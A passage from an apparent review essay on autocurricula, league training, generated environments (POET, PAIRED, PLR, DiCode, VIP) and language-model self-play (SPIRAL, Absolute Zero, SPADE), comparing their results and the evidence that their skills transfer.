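A large enough population solves the problem in a simplified model where strategies form layers and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. If the population includes an entire layer, any newcomer that beats all its members must come from a higher layer. Repeating this step moves the population upwards. The middle layers of Go are too large to include in full, but layers get smaller near the top, so fewer opponents are needed there. Human games may have helped AlphaStar so much partly because imitation let it start well above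 the largest layers.

The theory supports a limited version of the argument about richer worlds. A varied set of rivals can turn endless change into progress, but only within one game. Czarnecki and colleagues also argue that the variety of useful styles shrinks as players improve. An autocurriculum in a game of this shape should therefore produce fewer new strategies over time, much as happened in the later rounds of Core War.

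### AlphaStar's league of exploiters

Vinyals and colleagues built a league of agents with three different roles. Three main agents, one for each StarCraft race, trained to beat every other agent in the league. Three "main exploiters" trained only to find weaknesses in the current main agents. Six "league exploiters" looked for strategies that no agent in the league could beat. The exploiters didn't need to be good all-round players. The training program often reset them to the original network trained by imitation, which encouraged them to find new lines of attack.

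Saved copies of all these agents stayed in the league as opponents, and it contained almost 900 players by the end. The main agents chose many of their opponents by how hard they were to beat. If x is an agent's chance of beating an opponent, the opponent's weight in the draw is

(1 − x)^p,

where a larger p concentrates training on the hardest opponents. If p is 2, for example, opponents that the agent beats 90%, 50% and 10% of the time have weights of 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81. The hardest of the three would appear in about 76% of games and the easiest in about 1%. A rare strategy that beats the agent therefore gets a lot of attention, whereas an ordinary average over all opponents could hide it.

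In the simplified version of the training, plain self-play reached an Elo rating of 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 from a mix of self-play and hard past opponents. But the self-play agent won an average of 46% of games against its toughest past version, compared with 71% for the mix. Its rating made it look strong even though it had forgotten how to handle earlier opponents. Adding both kinds of exploiter to the mix raised the rating from 1,540 to 1,824.

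The full league apparently avoided cycles. Newer agents largely dominated older ones throughout the 44 days, and the mix of units that agents built kept changing. However, people had added the exploiters to the training method because ordinary competition wasn't enough. The penalty for departing from human play also limited how new the strategies could be.

### What carried over

The Capture the Flag agents generalised best. Without further training, they played well on newly generated maps, in teams of different sizes, and with unfamiliar human team-mates. In a tournament with 40 human players, people beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a team-mate, and these mixed teams won only about 5% of the time. The agents reacted faster than people and hit 80% of their targets, compared with 48% for humans, but they still won more often than people when their accuracy was reduced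 to about the human level.

The agents' behaviour also kept changing during training. They learned to follow a team-mate who carried the flag, then mostly stopped, and they defended their own base more often toward the end. By one measure, their play resembled human play most closely after 200,000 games, less than halfway through training. Jaderberg and colleagues also found that the agents' networks represented facts about the game that nobody had trained them to track, such as whether a team-mate held the flag. This is a kind of understanding, but it is limited to Capture the Flag.

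OpenAI Five also coped with unfamiliar human opponents. It had learned with items chosen partly at random, and it played well against people who bought all sorts of items. But it couldn't play the 100 heroes it hadn't trained with. Berner and colleagues found that training with 80 heroes instead of 17 slowed early learning by only about 20%, so a wider pool might have been feasible, though OpenAI Five would still have had to learn those heroes in training.

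Changes to the rules usually required more training too. Dota's developers released several new versions during the project, and the old policy played some of them well enough to adapt smoothly. The team introduced other changes by gradually raising the share of training games that used them from zero to 100%. When it suddenly gave the network control of buyback, an action that a script had handled, the agent misused it and its whole strategy got worse.

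The Divine Rapier, an item in Dota 2, made learning harder when it was available from the start. Berner and colleagues trained a second agent, Rerun, in the final version of the game. Its skill fell as it began to use the item, and it continued to improve when they banned it. The original agent, which first had access to the item late in training, did not have this problem. Adding an option makes an environment more complex, but it can lead an agent to a worse strategy if the option is available too early.

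AlphaStar's test was narrower. The publisher changed the set of maps a few weeks before the evaluation, and DeepMind tested AlphaStar only on the four old maps that remained instead of retraining it, so its strength on new maps is unknown.

Playing another game would have been much harder. OpenAI Five's network receives about 16,000 numbers that describe a Dota match and chooses among Dota actions, so it can't play StarCraft. The Capture the Flag agents received pixels and acted through a simulated gamepad, so they could be tested in another first-person game, but they were trained only to capture flags.

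The training methods carried over to other games far better than the trained agents did. OpenAI used the same learning algorithm for Dota and hide-and-seek, and Berner and colleagues expect their methods to work for any two-team contest that computers can simulate on a large enough scale. Reusing these methods would let engineers train agents for more contests, but it wouldn't make any single agent more general.

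### How people beat the agents

Even within one game, a high win rate can hide serious gaps in an agent's play. Berner and colleagues recognised that beating OG didn't prove OpenAI Five understood the game broadly, so they let the public play against it for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, or 99.0% excluding the 3,140 wins in games that people abandoned. Its 42 losses came against 29 teams, so some teams must have beaten it more than once.

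Jaderberg and colleagues gave two professional game testers more time to play as a team against the same two agents, on a complex map that the agents hadn't trained on. After six hours, the testers could win consistently. They had studied and mapped the agents' preferred routes, and they coordinated their attacks to avoid those routes. When the map changed every game, the testers won only 25% of the time, even after twelve hours of practice.

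This result gives some support to the idea that varied training makes agents robust. The agents had learned on a different map in each game, and people couldn't find a strategy that worked against them on all maps. But when the map stayed the same, people adapted to the agents, which kept following their usual routes. A general learner should have noticed that it was losing to the same plan.

AlphaStar has no comparable result. It played under anonymous accounts, and Vinyals and colleagues say their evaluation doesn't directly measure how easily people could exploit it over repeated games.

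Go is the strongest test because self-play has been most successful there. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary to beat KataGo, one of the best Go programs. The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It wins by leading KataGo into positions where the program makes serious blunders, not by playing Go well. The attack also beats other superhuman Go programs without further training, so the weakness isn't unique to KataGo. Human experts can learn the attack and consistently beat these programs without a computer's help, although they would have little hope of winning a normal game.

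Wang and colleagues report that the core weakness persists even in versions of KataGo trained against the attack. AlphaStar's main agents trained against exploiters in much the same way, so a league can expose a weakness without the agents learning the general lesson that would remove it.

These results count against the claim that competition produces robust understanding. KataGo had faced a huge number of strong opponents, but they were versions of itself, and their training did little to encourage moves that looked bad. KataGo learned to beat the kind of play that self-play produces. This is enough to defeat nearly everyone in ordinary games, so its skill is real, but it leaves gaps that a deliberate search can find.

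### Complex worlds with little variety

Defenders of the argument about richer worlds can reply that these games were complex without being varied. A Dota player has to keep track of many things, but every match has the same goal, much the same map and the same basic rules. Clune had made a similar point about self-play in Dota, and the hide-and-seek team also expected more diverse environments to make skills more general. *Open-ended Environments for Advancing RL*, a 2020 talk at the machine learning conference ICML, treated Capture the Flag and StarCraft as steps toward environments that could keep growing in complexity, and discussed how to generate more open-ended ones.

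The reply is plausible, and the evidence from changing maps supports it. But if it is right, adding skilled rivals to a complex game doesn't produce general ability, at least at the scale of these projects. A large number of situations doesn't provide enough variety either. Go has more possible positions than any program could visit, and KataGo still had a weakness that people could exploit. These games seem to lack variety in goals and rules.

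By 2025, Silver, a leading author of AlphaStar and AlphaZero, had turned from simulated games to learning from real-world experience. Two of the game experiments from 2026 start with pretrained models. GPT-6 Astra plays hide-and-seek, and GPT-4.1 mini writes warriors for Core War. Both models could already attempt tasks far outside these games before they played them. Researchers have also applied self-play to language models, which makes it harder to tell what an agent learned from its rivals and what it already knew from human text.

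## Environments generated to match the learner: POET and regret-based design

In Dota and StarCraft, agents faced better and better rivals in worlds whose goals and rules hardly changed. Clune proposed letting an algorithm design the world as well. The algorithm has to identify environments worth training in, because an agent learns little from tasks it always or never completes.

### Obstacle courses that grow with the walkers

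Clune helped to build an early system of this kind at Uber AI Labs. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) tested it on a simulated two-legged walker. The walker moves from left to right along a two-dimensional obstacle course. It earns reward mainly for moving forward and loses 100 points if it falls. A course counts as solved when the walker reaches the far end and scores at least 230.

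POET starts with a single pair, a flat course and a random neural network that controls the walker. It then repeats four steps, though it performs the first two and the last only at intervals:

1. It copies courses on which the paired agent already scores at least 200, and randomly changes settings such as the height of the stumps, the width of the gaps and the roughness of the ground.
2. It tries an agent on each new course and rejects the course if the score is below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy). Courses that differ most from earlier ones get priority. Each course that passes gets its own agent.
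3. It trains every agent on its own course, using evolution strategies. This method tries many small random changes to a network and moves the network towards the changes that score well.
4. It tests each agent on the other courses. If a visiting agent does better than the resident one, either immediately or after one training step, a copy of the visitor replaces it.

Only a limited number of courses are active at once, and new ones replace the oldest.

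The walkers never meet, so they don't compete, and they help each other only through the fourth step. In one run, a walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle along in a crouch. POET created a version of the course with small stumps, and a copy of this walker stumbled over them until it learned to stand and jump. POET then moved the upright walker back to the flat course, where it eventually scored 349, compared with 309 for the crouching walker after the same amount of training.

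In each run, POET made roughly 19,000 attempts to replace an agent, and about half succeeded. When Wang and colleagues turned transfer off, POET never solved a course that combined high stumps, wide gaps and very rough ground.

### Could simpler training have done the same?

Wang and colleagues trained new agents directly on courses that POET had created and solved, using the same learning method. On three courses, which had wide gaps, rugged hills and high stumps, the best of five attempts scored 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The agents walked to an obstacle and stopped, because standing still avoided the penalty for falling.

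The researchers then tried a hand-made curriculum. It started with flat ground and moved the obstacle settings a step closer to those of the target course each time the agent scored well enough. This often worked for the easiest of three categories of target, but it couldn't match POET on the two harder ones.

The failed agents had the same kind of network and learning method as POET's, so they lacked the right sequence of experience. This is good evidence that a generated curriculum can take agents past points where direct training gets stuck. Ngo's hard paths hypothesis describes this difficulty, and POET found a way around it that the researchers' own curriculum did not provide.

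However, the comparison favours POET in two ways. All the targets were courses that POET had already solved, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET can't guarantee reaching a target chosen in advance. The hand-made curriculum also got only as much training as POET had used on the line of courses leading to the target, which leaves out the many other branches POET had to explore without knowing which would be useful.

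### Running out of terrain

POET's first version could create only a few kinds of obstacle, each with a maximum size. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced these settings with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. Evolution can add parts to this network, so in principle the network can produce any landscape.

This change required a new measure of novelty, since there was no longer a short list of obstacle settings to compare. Enhanced POET ranks all its agents by their scores on each course and treats a course as new if it puts them in an unusual order. For example, a walker that keeps one leg raised wastes energy on flat ground and comes last there, but it may come first among high stumps. When Wang and colleagues tested this measure on the old obstacles, it took about 82% more computation than the hand-made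 one to reach the same variety, but it doesn't depend on what the environments contain.

To test whether novelty lasted, the researchers counted the courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for all the agents produced so far and that the system later solved. The count requires both novelty and learnability, much like Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness. The original POET's count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. Enhanced POET's count rose almost steadily for all 60,000 iterations, slowing slightly after 30,000. That run took 12 days on 750 processor cores.

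Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the extra training that harder courses need, but they expect novelty to run out eventually because a walker can cross only so many kinds of ground. The two curves show that the range of possible environments can limit an open-ended process even when the rest of the system is working. They also support the suggestion that some of the plateaus in artificial life came from worlds that were too simple.

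Wang and colleagues tested simpler training methods on 15 courses from five POET runs. They tried direct training and a new hand-made curriculum, each with both evolution strategies and PPO, the algorithm OpenAI used for hide-and-seek. These methods solved courses from early in the runs but did much worse on those from the middle and end.

None of this made any single agent general. Wang and colleagues found that agents tended to specialise in particular terrain, so the variety of skills was spread across the population. Every agent was still a two-legged walker trying to move to the right. POET therefore provides good evidence that new behaviour can keep appearing, but little evidence that the skills transfer to other tasks.

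### Regret, and three mazes

The limits of 50 and 300 points make sense for this walker but would mean nothing in a maze. Regret is a more general way to identify useful environments. The regret of a policy π in an environment θ is

Regret(π, θ) = U(π*, θ) − U(π, θ),

where U is the total reward that a policy can expect and π* is the best possible policy for that environment. Regret therefore measures how much room the agent has to improve.

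Suppose an agent earns 1 point for reaching the goal of a maze and nothing otherwise. It might face these three mazes:

| Maze | Best attainable score | Learner's average score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial: the goal is next to the start | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Impossible: walls surround the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| At the learner's edge | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

An adversary that minimises the learner's score chooses the impossible maze, because 0 is the lowest score in the table. The learner can't improve there, so the adversary never has a reason to switch. An adversary that maximises regret chooses the third maze. Once the learner succeeds there 90% of the time, its regret falls to 0.1, and the adversary does better by finding a new maze.

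The formula has an obvious practical problem, which is that nobody usually knows the best attainable score. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, use a second agent to estimate it. Their method, PAIRED, trains three networks together. A builder places the start, the goal and the walls. The learner and the second agent then each attempt the maze several times, and the estimated regret is

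the second agent's best score − the learner's average score.

The builder and the second agent receive this number as their reward, while the learner receives its negative. If the builder makes an impossible maze, both agents score 0, so the builder's reward is also 0.

The builder also has a reason to start with easy mazes if faster solutions earn more reward. Suppose the learner fails two mazes, and the second agent scores 0.9 on the short one and 0.6 on the long one. The short maze has more regret, so the builder prefers it until the learner can solve it. This produces an autocurriculum between the learner and the builder.

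But the second agent is only a stand-in. A solvable maze that neither agent can solve has an estimated regret of 0, just like an impossible one. Dennis and colleagues prove that the learner will have the smallest possible worst-case regret if the game reaches an equilibrium in which the builder and second agent jointly do as well as they can against the learner, but they acknowledge that systems of several learning agents don't always reach one.

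In their experiments, PAIRED's mazes needed longer and longer paths as training went on, and its learner solved more complex mazes than learners trained by the other methods. The researchers also tested the learners zero-shot on mazes designed by people. PAIRED's learner succeeded in 40% of attempts at a maze called Labyrinth and 18% at one called Maze. A learner trained against a score-minimising adversary succeeded in 10% and 0%, and one trained on random mazes solved neither.

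This is better evidence of transfer than the hide-and-seek team found, because one agent handled new layouts without further training. But the new tasks were still very similar to the old ones, with the same grid, actions and kind of goal. The learner also failed most attempts at the two mazes.

It's harder to say whether PAIRED is better than POET. Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with a simplified substitute for POET, which had populations of agents and score-minimising adversaries but lacked POET's filter against impossible environments. That filter addresses the problem PAIRED was meant to solve.

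### Replaying good levels instead of building them

Regret can also be used without training a builder, since random generation can be enough if the system keeps the environments where estimated regret is high. Researchers call one version of an environment, such as a single maze, a level. Prioritised Level Replay (PLR) generates levels at random, estimates the learner's regret on each, and stores those with the highest estimates. It then trains the learner on stored levels, favouring those with high estimates and those it hasn't used for a long time.

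ACCEL also mutates stored levels that have high estimated regret, making small random changes so that difficult levels can develop from simple ones, as in POET. Unlike POET, it trains a single agent on all the levels, which is closer to the original argument about general intelligence. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), which introduced ACCEL, says that one desktop graphics processor is enough for training. The original POET runs took about ten days on 256 processor cores.

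These methods choose environments but not opponents, and AlphaStar's league did the reverse. *MAESTRO* (2023) chooses both together, because how useful a level is can depend on the opponent. Suppose a learner's regret in level X is 0.5 against opponent A and 0.4 against opponent B, while in level Y it is 0 against A and 0.8 against B. Average regret is higher in X than in Y, and higher against B than against A. Choosing the level and the opponent separately by these averages would pair X with B, for a regret of 0.4, but pairing Y with B gives 0.8.

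According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), MAESTRO keeps a population of earlier policies as co-players and stores a separate set of levels for each. When a new level arrives, the learner plays it against co-players, and MAESTRO stores the pairs of level and co-player with high estimated regret. If the level never changes, this becomes a version of AlphaStar's method of choosing difficult opponents, with regret replacing the chance of losing.

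*MAESTRO* reports better results than several strong alternatives in competitive two-player games with discrete moves or continuous control. This supports the idea that combining rivals with a changing environment works better than using either alone. But the method is designed for two players with directly opposed interests, so it doesn't address the problems within groups that Leibo and colleagues considered important.

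### When the estimate isn't regret

PLR and ACCEL estimate regret without training a second agent, usually by calculating it from the learner's own records. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) found that these calculations often measure something other than regret.

One common regret score is the highest reward the learner has ever earned on a level minus the reward it predicts it will get. Suppose a robot has mastered a level and always scores 1, but predicts only 0.6 because it can't see much of its surroundings. This badly calibrated prediction produces a score of 0.4 even though the true regret is 0, so the level stays in use when the robot has nothing left to learn from it.

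Rutherford and colleagues tested this in a simulated robot-navigation task, using 2,500 levels with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%. They wanted to identify the levels that the robot solved sometimes but not always. The score just described didn't correlate with whether a level was of this kind, though it correlated slightly with the success rate. Another popular score correlated weakly with whether a level was of this kind, but it was so noisy that it also prioritized levels the robot had already mastered. When the task involved several robots, the latest methods did no better than training on random levels.

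Regret itself worked well in tasks simple enough for the researchers to calculate it exactly, so the problem lies in the estimates. As a replacement, Rutherford and colleagues propose a measure called learnability:

p × (1 − p),

where p is the learner's success rate on a level. It is 0 for levels that the learner always or never solves, 0.09 at a success rate of 90%, and highest, at 0.25, when the rate is 50%. By default, their method tries 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability, and mixes them equally with new random ones. It beat PLR, ACCEL and random sampling in all four of their test settings.

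The success rate is simple to use, but it requires every attempt to either succeed or fail. POET's original filter also used actual performance, so this is in some ways a return to the older approach. The result is evidence against the more elaborate claims for regret-based curricula, but it still supports the underlying idea that agents learn more from tasks at the edge of their ability.

### When true regret stops the learning

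Even a perfect estimate of regret can lead to a poor curriculum. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with T-shaped mazes. The goal is at the end of the left or right arm, and the agent can't tell which before it chooses. It gets 1 point for the correct choice and −1 for the wrong one.

The best policy for a particular T-maze turns the correct way and scores 1. An agent that doesn't know which maze it's in can only guess, so it averages 0. Its regret is therefore 1 in both mazes, and practice can't reduce it. If there are also ordinary mazes in which reaching the goal is worth 0.9, regret in those can't exceed 0.9, so an adversary that maximises regret keeps choosing T-mazes, even if the agent hasn't learned to solve any of the ordinary ones.

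The adversary has maximized regret as designed, because regret counts everything that a perfectly informed player could gain, including gains that no learner could achieve with the information it has. Beukman and colleagues propose ReMiDi, a method that first lets the game settle on the levels with the highest regret. It then keeps the agent's behaviour fixed in the situations that can arise there and repeats the process on the remaining levels. In their experiments, agents trained with ReMiDi kept learning after ordinary regret-based training had stalled, but they describe it as a proof of concept and say that running it until it covers every level would be infeasible in practice.

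Learnability doesn't solve this problem either. An agent that guesses in a T-maze succeeds half the time, which gives the level the highest possible score of 0.25. Worlds with more hidden information or chance will have more levels like this, so the problem may grow as environments become more like the real world.

### Worlds written as code

All of these systems search a space that people defined. PAIRED can place blocks on a grid, and Enhanced POET can reshape the ground, but neither can add a tool, a language or a new kind of goal. Language models may help because they can write programs, and a program could in principle describe any environment that a computer can simulate. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence covers the same range of environments.

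*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) tested this in Craftax, a game in which the player gathers resources, makes tools and fights on a series of increasingly dangerous floors. The player is an agent trained from scratch with reinforcement learning, and a separate language model, Qwen3-235B, writes its training levels. Other recent work generates environments for agents that are themselves language models.

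To create each new level, the system, called DiCode, selects an earlier level that the agent solves at least half the time. It favours levels with high learnability and skips those that already have a descendant the agent can solve reasonably often. DiCode gives the language model a description of the chosen level and the agent's success rates. The model describes a new level in words, then writes Python code that sets the starting conditions, rules and goal. The code can, for instance, give the agent better equipment or change how much damage an enemy does. DiCode discards code that won't run. A fifth of training always takes place in the normal game.

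In one case, the language model first wrote a level that placed workstations and materials near the agent, so that the agent could practise making iron armour. When the agent got good at this, the language model wrote a version without that help. The agent's success rate on the training levels stayed at about 50% throughout the part of the run that Mitsides and colleagues examined.

After two billion training steps, the researchers tested the agents on 1,024 new Craftax worlds. DiCode's agents earned an average of 48.55 points, about 17% more than the 41.59 earned by the best alternative. They made iron armour in 47% of games, compared with at most 15% for the other methods. They defeated a gnome warrior in 15% of games and a gnome archer in 11%, whereas agents trained by the other methods never defeated either.

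That best alternative was ordinary training on a new random world in each game. PLR and the learnability method of Rutherford and colleagues didn't beat it. This is further evidence that random sampling is a strong baseline, but in Craftax these methods could choose only among random layouts, which don't affect what an agent needs to make before it can progress.

Mitsides and colleagues also removed or weakened parts of DiCode to see what mattered:

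| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 48.55 |
| Earlier levels selected at random | 46.44 |
| Much smaller language model (Qwen 30B) | 44.38 |
| Language model sets only the goal | 42.82 |
| Language model gets no information about the agent or earlier levels | 41.12 |

The last row is the most interesting for the argument about richer worlds. Without feedback, the language model's knowledge of what makes a sensible level gave the agent no advantage over ordinary training. The benefit came from matching levels to the learner, as POET and PAIRED try to do. But the larger language model wrote better curricula, so human knowledge probably contributed too, even though the agent never saw human data.

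People also supplied the first levels, the interface between the code and the game, and a bonus for completing each level's goal. Without this bonus, the agent collected the game's easy early rewards and ignored the skill the level was meant to teach. The researchers set the bonus to at least twice what the agent currently earned in the normal game.

DiCode relaxes the limit on the design space without removing it. Mitsides and colleagues point out that the language model can rearrange Craftax and adjust its rules but can't invent entirely new physics or mechanics. They also recognise that scoring levels by learnability can keep favouring ones whose outcome depends on chance, and they suggest checking whether the success rate is changing. They tested DiCode only in Craftax, so the results show that the curriculum produced a better Craftax player, which is a much narrower achievement than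 general intelligence.

### Judging progress from video

A success rate can also hide progress. *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, July 2026) describes a team of StarCraft units that had won none of its games. A recording showed the team gaining a clear advantage and then losing to the last enemy. The task's learnability was 0 because the success rate, p, was 0, but another round of training raised the win rate to about 80%.

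The VIP method shows a recording of the latest policy to a small language model that can process video, and the model picks the agents' next training task. It chooses among 12 existing StarCraft maps at different difficulty settings, so VIP addresses the problem of judging progress but doesn't add new environments to the design space.

Pantè and colleagues gave the agents further training on each of three held-out maps and then measured their win rates:

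| Earlier training | 10 marines against 11 | 3 Stalkers against 4 Zealots | 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIP | 53% | 84% | 76% |
| VIP without video | 51% | 0% | 21% |
| Random choice of tasks | 49% | 0% | 59% |
| None | 40% | 4% | 16% |
| PLR, better of two versions | 4% | 0% | 3% |

VIP's advantage is clear on the second map, but on the first it is well within the uncertainty of the results, which come from five runs per method. The random curriculum did far better than PLR on two of the three maps, as one might expect from the findings of Rutherford and colleagues.

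Training from scratch with carefully tuned settings beat VIP on two of the maps, but finding those settings took about 17 billion steps of experience for each map, compared with 160 million for VIP's entire curriculum. This suggests that a good curriculum can replace a lot of trial and error by engineers.

It's weaker evidence for open-ended learning among agents. The agents learned to cooperate, but they fought the game's built-in opponents, which don't learn. Pantè and colleagues also allowed 10 million steps of further training on every held-out map because zero-shot transfer between these maps is unlikely to work. After a curriculum of 16 tasks, the agents still had to learn each new combination of units largely through practice.

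## Language models trained by self-play

An agent that has learned Dota can't attempt an algebra problem, so the game experiments couldn't show whether competition had improved its general reasoning. Because a pretrained language model takes in and produces text, researchers can train it on a game and then test it on mathematics. If keeping up with rivals builds general ability, its mathematics scores should rise.

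The results are harder to interpret, though, because the model had trained on a great deal of human mathematics before its first game. Its score could have improved because it learned something new from the game, or because the game led it to use what it had already learned.

Developers often improve language models with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's final answers and rewards correct ones. People usually supply the problems, but in self-play the model does, either by acting as its own opponent or by writing its own exercises.

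### Better at mathematics after tic-tac-toe and poker

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on three two-player text games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn Poker (a form of poker with three cards), and a negotiation game in which players trade resources they value differently. One network plays both sides, with instructions specifying which player it is. It writes out its reasoning before each move and is rewarded only at the end of the game, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

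Training one network towards two opposite goals is unstable. The method therefore keeps a running average b of the results for each role in each game, and learns from

A = R − b,

where R is the result of the latest game. Suppose the first player in tic-tac-toe averages 0.4 and the second −0.4. A win then counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second, so the network gets no credit for the advantage of moving first. Without these separate averages, the model stopped writing out its reasoning, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

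Liu and colleagues tested the models on eight sets of questions that had not appeared in training. Six were in mathematics, one was in graduate-level science and one covered many subjects.

| Model | Average before the games (%) | Average after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.9 |
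| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 61.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 74.1 | 75.9 |

This is much wider transfer than the hide-and-seek agents showed. But only base models made large gains, and these haven't yet had the training that developers use to make a model follow instructions or reason at length. The other three models gained two points or less. The base models may therefore have learned much the same things from the games as they would have from that later training.

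Training Qwen3-4B-Base on 12,000 mathematics problems raised its average score by 12 points, slightly more than the 10.5 points it gained from training on the games. Training on both, in the order that worked better, raised the score by 13.9 points. This is far less than the two separate gains combined, so the two kinds of training must overlap a lot.

Some of the improvement was probably basic. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games against Gemini-2.0-Flash, a Google model, while a player that moved at random won 24.5%. Poor reasoning alone shouldn't make a player worse than random, so the model may often have lost by giving an illegal or badly formatted move.

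The comparison with fixed opponents is more favourable to the autocurriculum idea. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on Kuhn Poker, self-play raised its average on the eight tests from 34.0 to 43.4. Training against a fixed model instead lowered it, to 33.4 with Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite and 29.6 with Mistral-Small-3. The model trained against Gemini learned to beat it, winning 62.5% of games late in training compared with none at the start, but this didn't help it on the tests. Liu and colleagues conclude that it had learned to exploit a static opponent. It also lost every early game, so there was little it could have learned from the rewards at that stage, whereas self-play provides an equal opponent from the beginning.

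The self-play model kept winning 50–52% of games against its own recent versions, but it would also do so if it were cycling through strategies without improving, as in rock-paper-scissors. Its win rate against Gemini-2.0-Flash is better evidence of progress, because it rose from 12.5% to 67.4% across the three games.

To investigate why poker would help with algebra, Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to look for habits of reasoning in the model's transcripts. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions, as one would expect if it used the habit only where it was useful. It is plausible that the model learned these habits in the games and applied them to mathematics, but working through cases is also common in human mathematical writing, and the games may just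 have made the model do it more often.

### A model that sets its own exercises

SPIRAL's designers chose the games. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, let the model write its own tasks, all of them about short Python programs. Each task involves a program, an input and the output that the program produces from it. The model proposes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The same model then has to supply whatever is missing:

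- the output, given the program and the input (deduction)
- an input that would produce the output, given the program (abduction)
- the program, given some examples of inputs and outputs and a short description (induction)

Python also checks the answers, so the model can't reward itself for a mistake. The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. After that, the model is shown samples of its own earlier tasks and told to write something different.

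The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of attempts that the solver gets right. It is 0 if s is 0 or 1, and 1 − s otherwise. If the solver makes eight attempts, for example, the rewards are as follows, with the learnability score of Rutherford and colleagues for comparison:

| Correct attempts | Proposer's reward, 1 − s | Learnability, s(1 − s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.109 |
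| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.109 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

Unlike learnability, this reward is highest for tasks that the solver completes in only one of its attempts, although Zhao and colleagues say it is highest for tasks of moderate difficulty.

This training raised the average scores of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a model specialised in programming, from 56.6 to 61.6 on three programming tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 on six mathematics tests. The model improved at mathematics even though the exercises were about Python and it wrote them itself. Its combined score was 1.8 points above that of the best earlier model of this size trained on problems written by people. Several models trained on mathematics problems written by people were still better at mathematics, with averages of up to 45.8.

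Most of the gain came from practising on checkable tasks, and relatively little from the autocurriculum, in which the model learns which tasks to set. In a test with the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, the full method raised the overall average by 7 points. When the researchers trained the model only to solve tasks, and not to propose better ones, the average still rose by 5.6 points. The proposer did change somewhat during this training, because it shared a network with the solver.

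### Writing the whole environment

Absolute Zero's tasks end after one answer. In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the model writes complete environments as Python programs, in which an agent can act, observe the result and act again. The same model then plays in them. In one setting the environments are puzzle games, and in the other they are sets of simulated software tools with requests from a user.

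The model also writes a hint for each environment. The agent plays with and without the hint, and the difference between its average scores is an estimate of regret. In a generated task about audio, the agent averaged 0.65 with the hint and 0.30 without it, so the estimated regret was 0.35. As in PAIRED, impossible and fully mastered environments have no regret, but the agent with the hint replaces PAIRED's second agent.

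A very generous hint also produces high regret, which is a weakness. The instructions forbid revealing the exact answer, but Liu and colleagues say that one of their hints gave away the method "almost outright". However, regret makes up only 40% of the designer's reward. The other 60% depends on whether the agent wins close to half of its games without the hint.

The designer also gets two kinds of material to work from: passages sampled from a large collection of documents, and a memory of earlier environments with high regret. Liu and colleagues compared several versions of the puzzle-game training on Qwen3-30B-A3B, using eight held-out tests:

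| Training | Average (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 50.2 |
| SPADE | 58.3 |
| SPADE without the documents | 53.5 |
| SPADE without the memory | 53.2 |
| SPADE with no memory and an untrained designer | 40.5 |
| Fixed set of environments written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
| Fixed set written by Qwen3-30B-A3B itself | 51.4 |
| 400 environments built by people, with adjustable difficulty | 53.0 |

A curriculum that adapts to the learner therefore did better than a fixed one, even one written by a stronger model. Most surprisingly, in the version with an untrained designer and no memory, the model ended up worse than before training, even though the environments were as varied as SPADE's. Variety doesn't seem to help if the environments are too easy or too hard. Because this version lacked both the memory and the designer's training, the comparison doesn't show which mattered more.

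SPADE's average gain also combines large and small improvements. Four of the eight tests consist of automatically generated puzzles, which are fairly close to what the model practised, and it gained an average of 13.2 points on these. It gained 2.9 on the other four, which cover competition mathematics, science and programming. On the three tool-use tests, it similarly gained 13.9 points where the tasks most resembled its generated environments, and 5.7 and 3.6 on the other two. The training did transfer to tasks that people designed separately, but it helped less when those tasks were less like the ones the model had practised.

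### Did the model already know how?

The main objection to all three systems is that training may only draw out abilities that the model already acquired from human text. *Reward is enough* attributes AlphaZero's skill to the reward, which is reasonable for a network that began with random weights but not for one that was already trained on textbooks.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tests the objection by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

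pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

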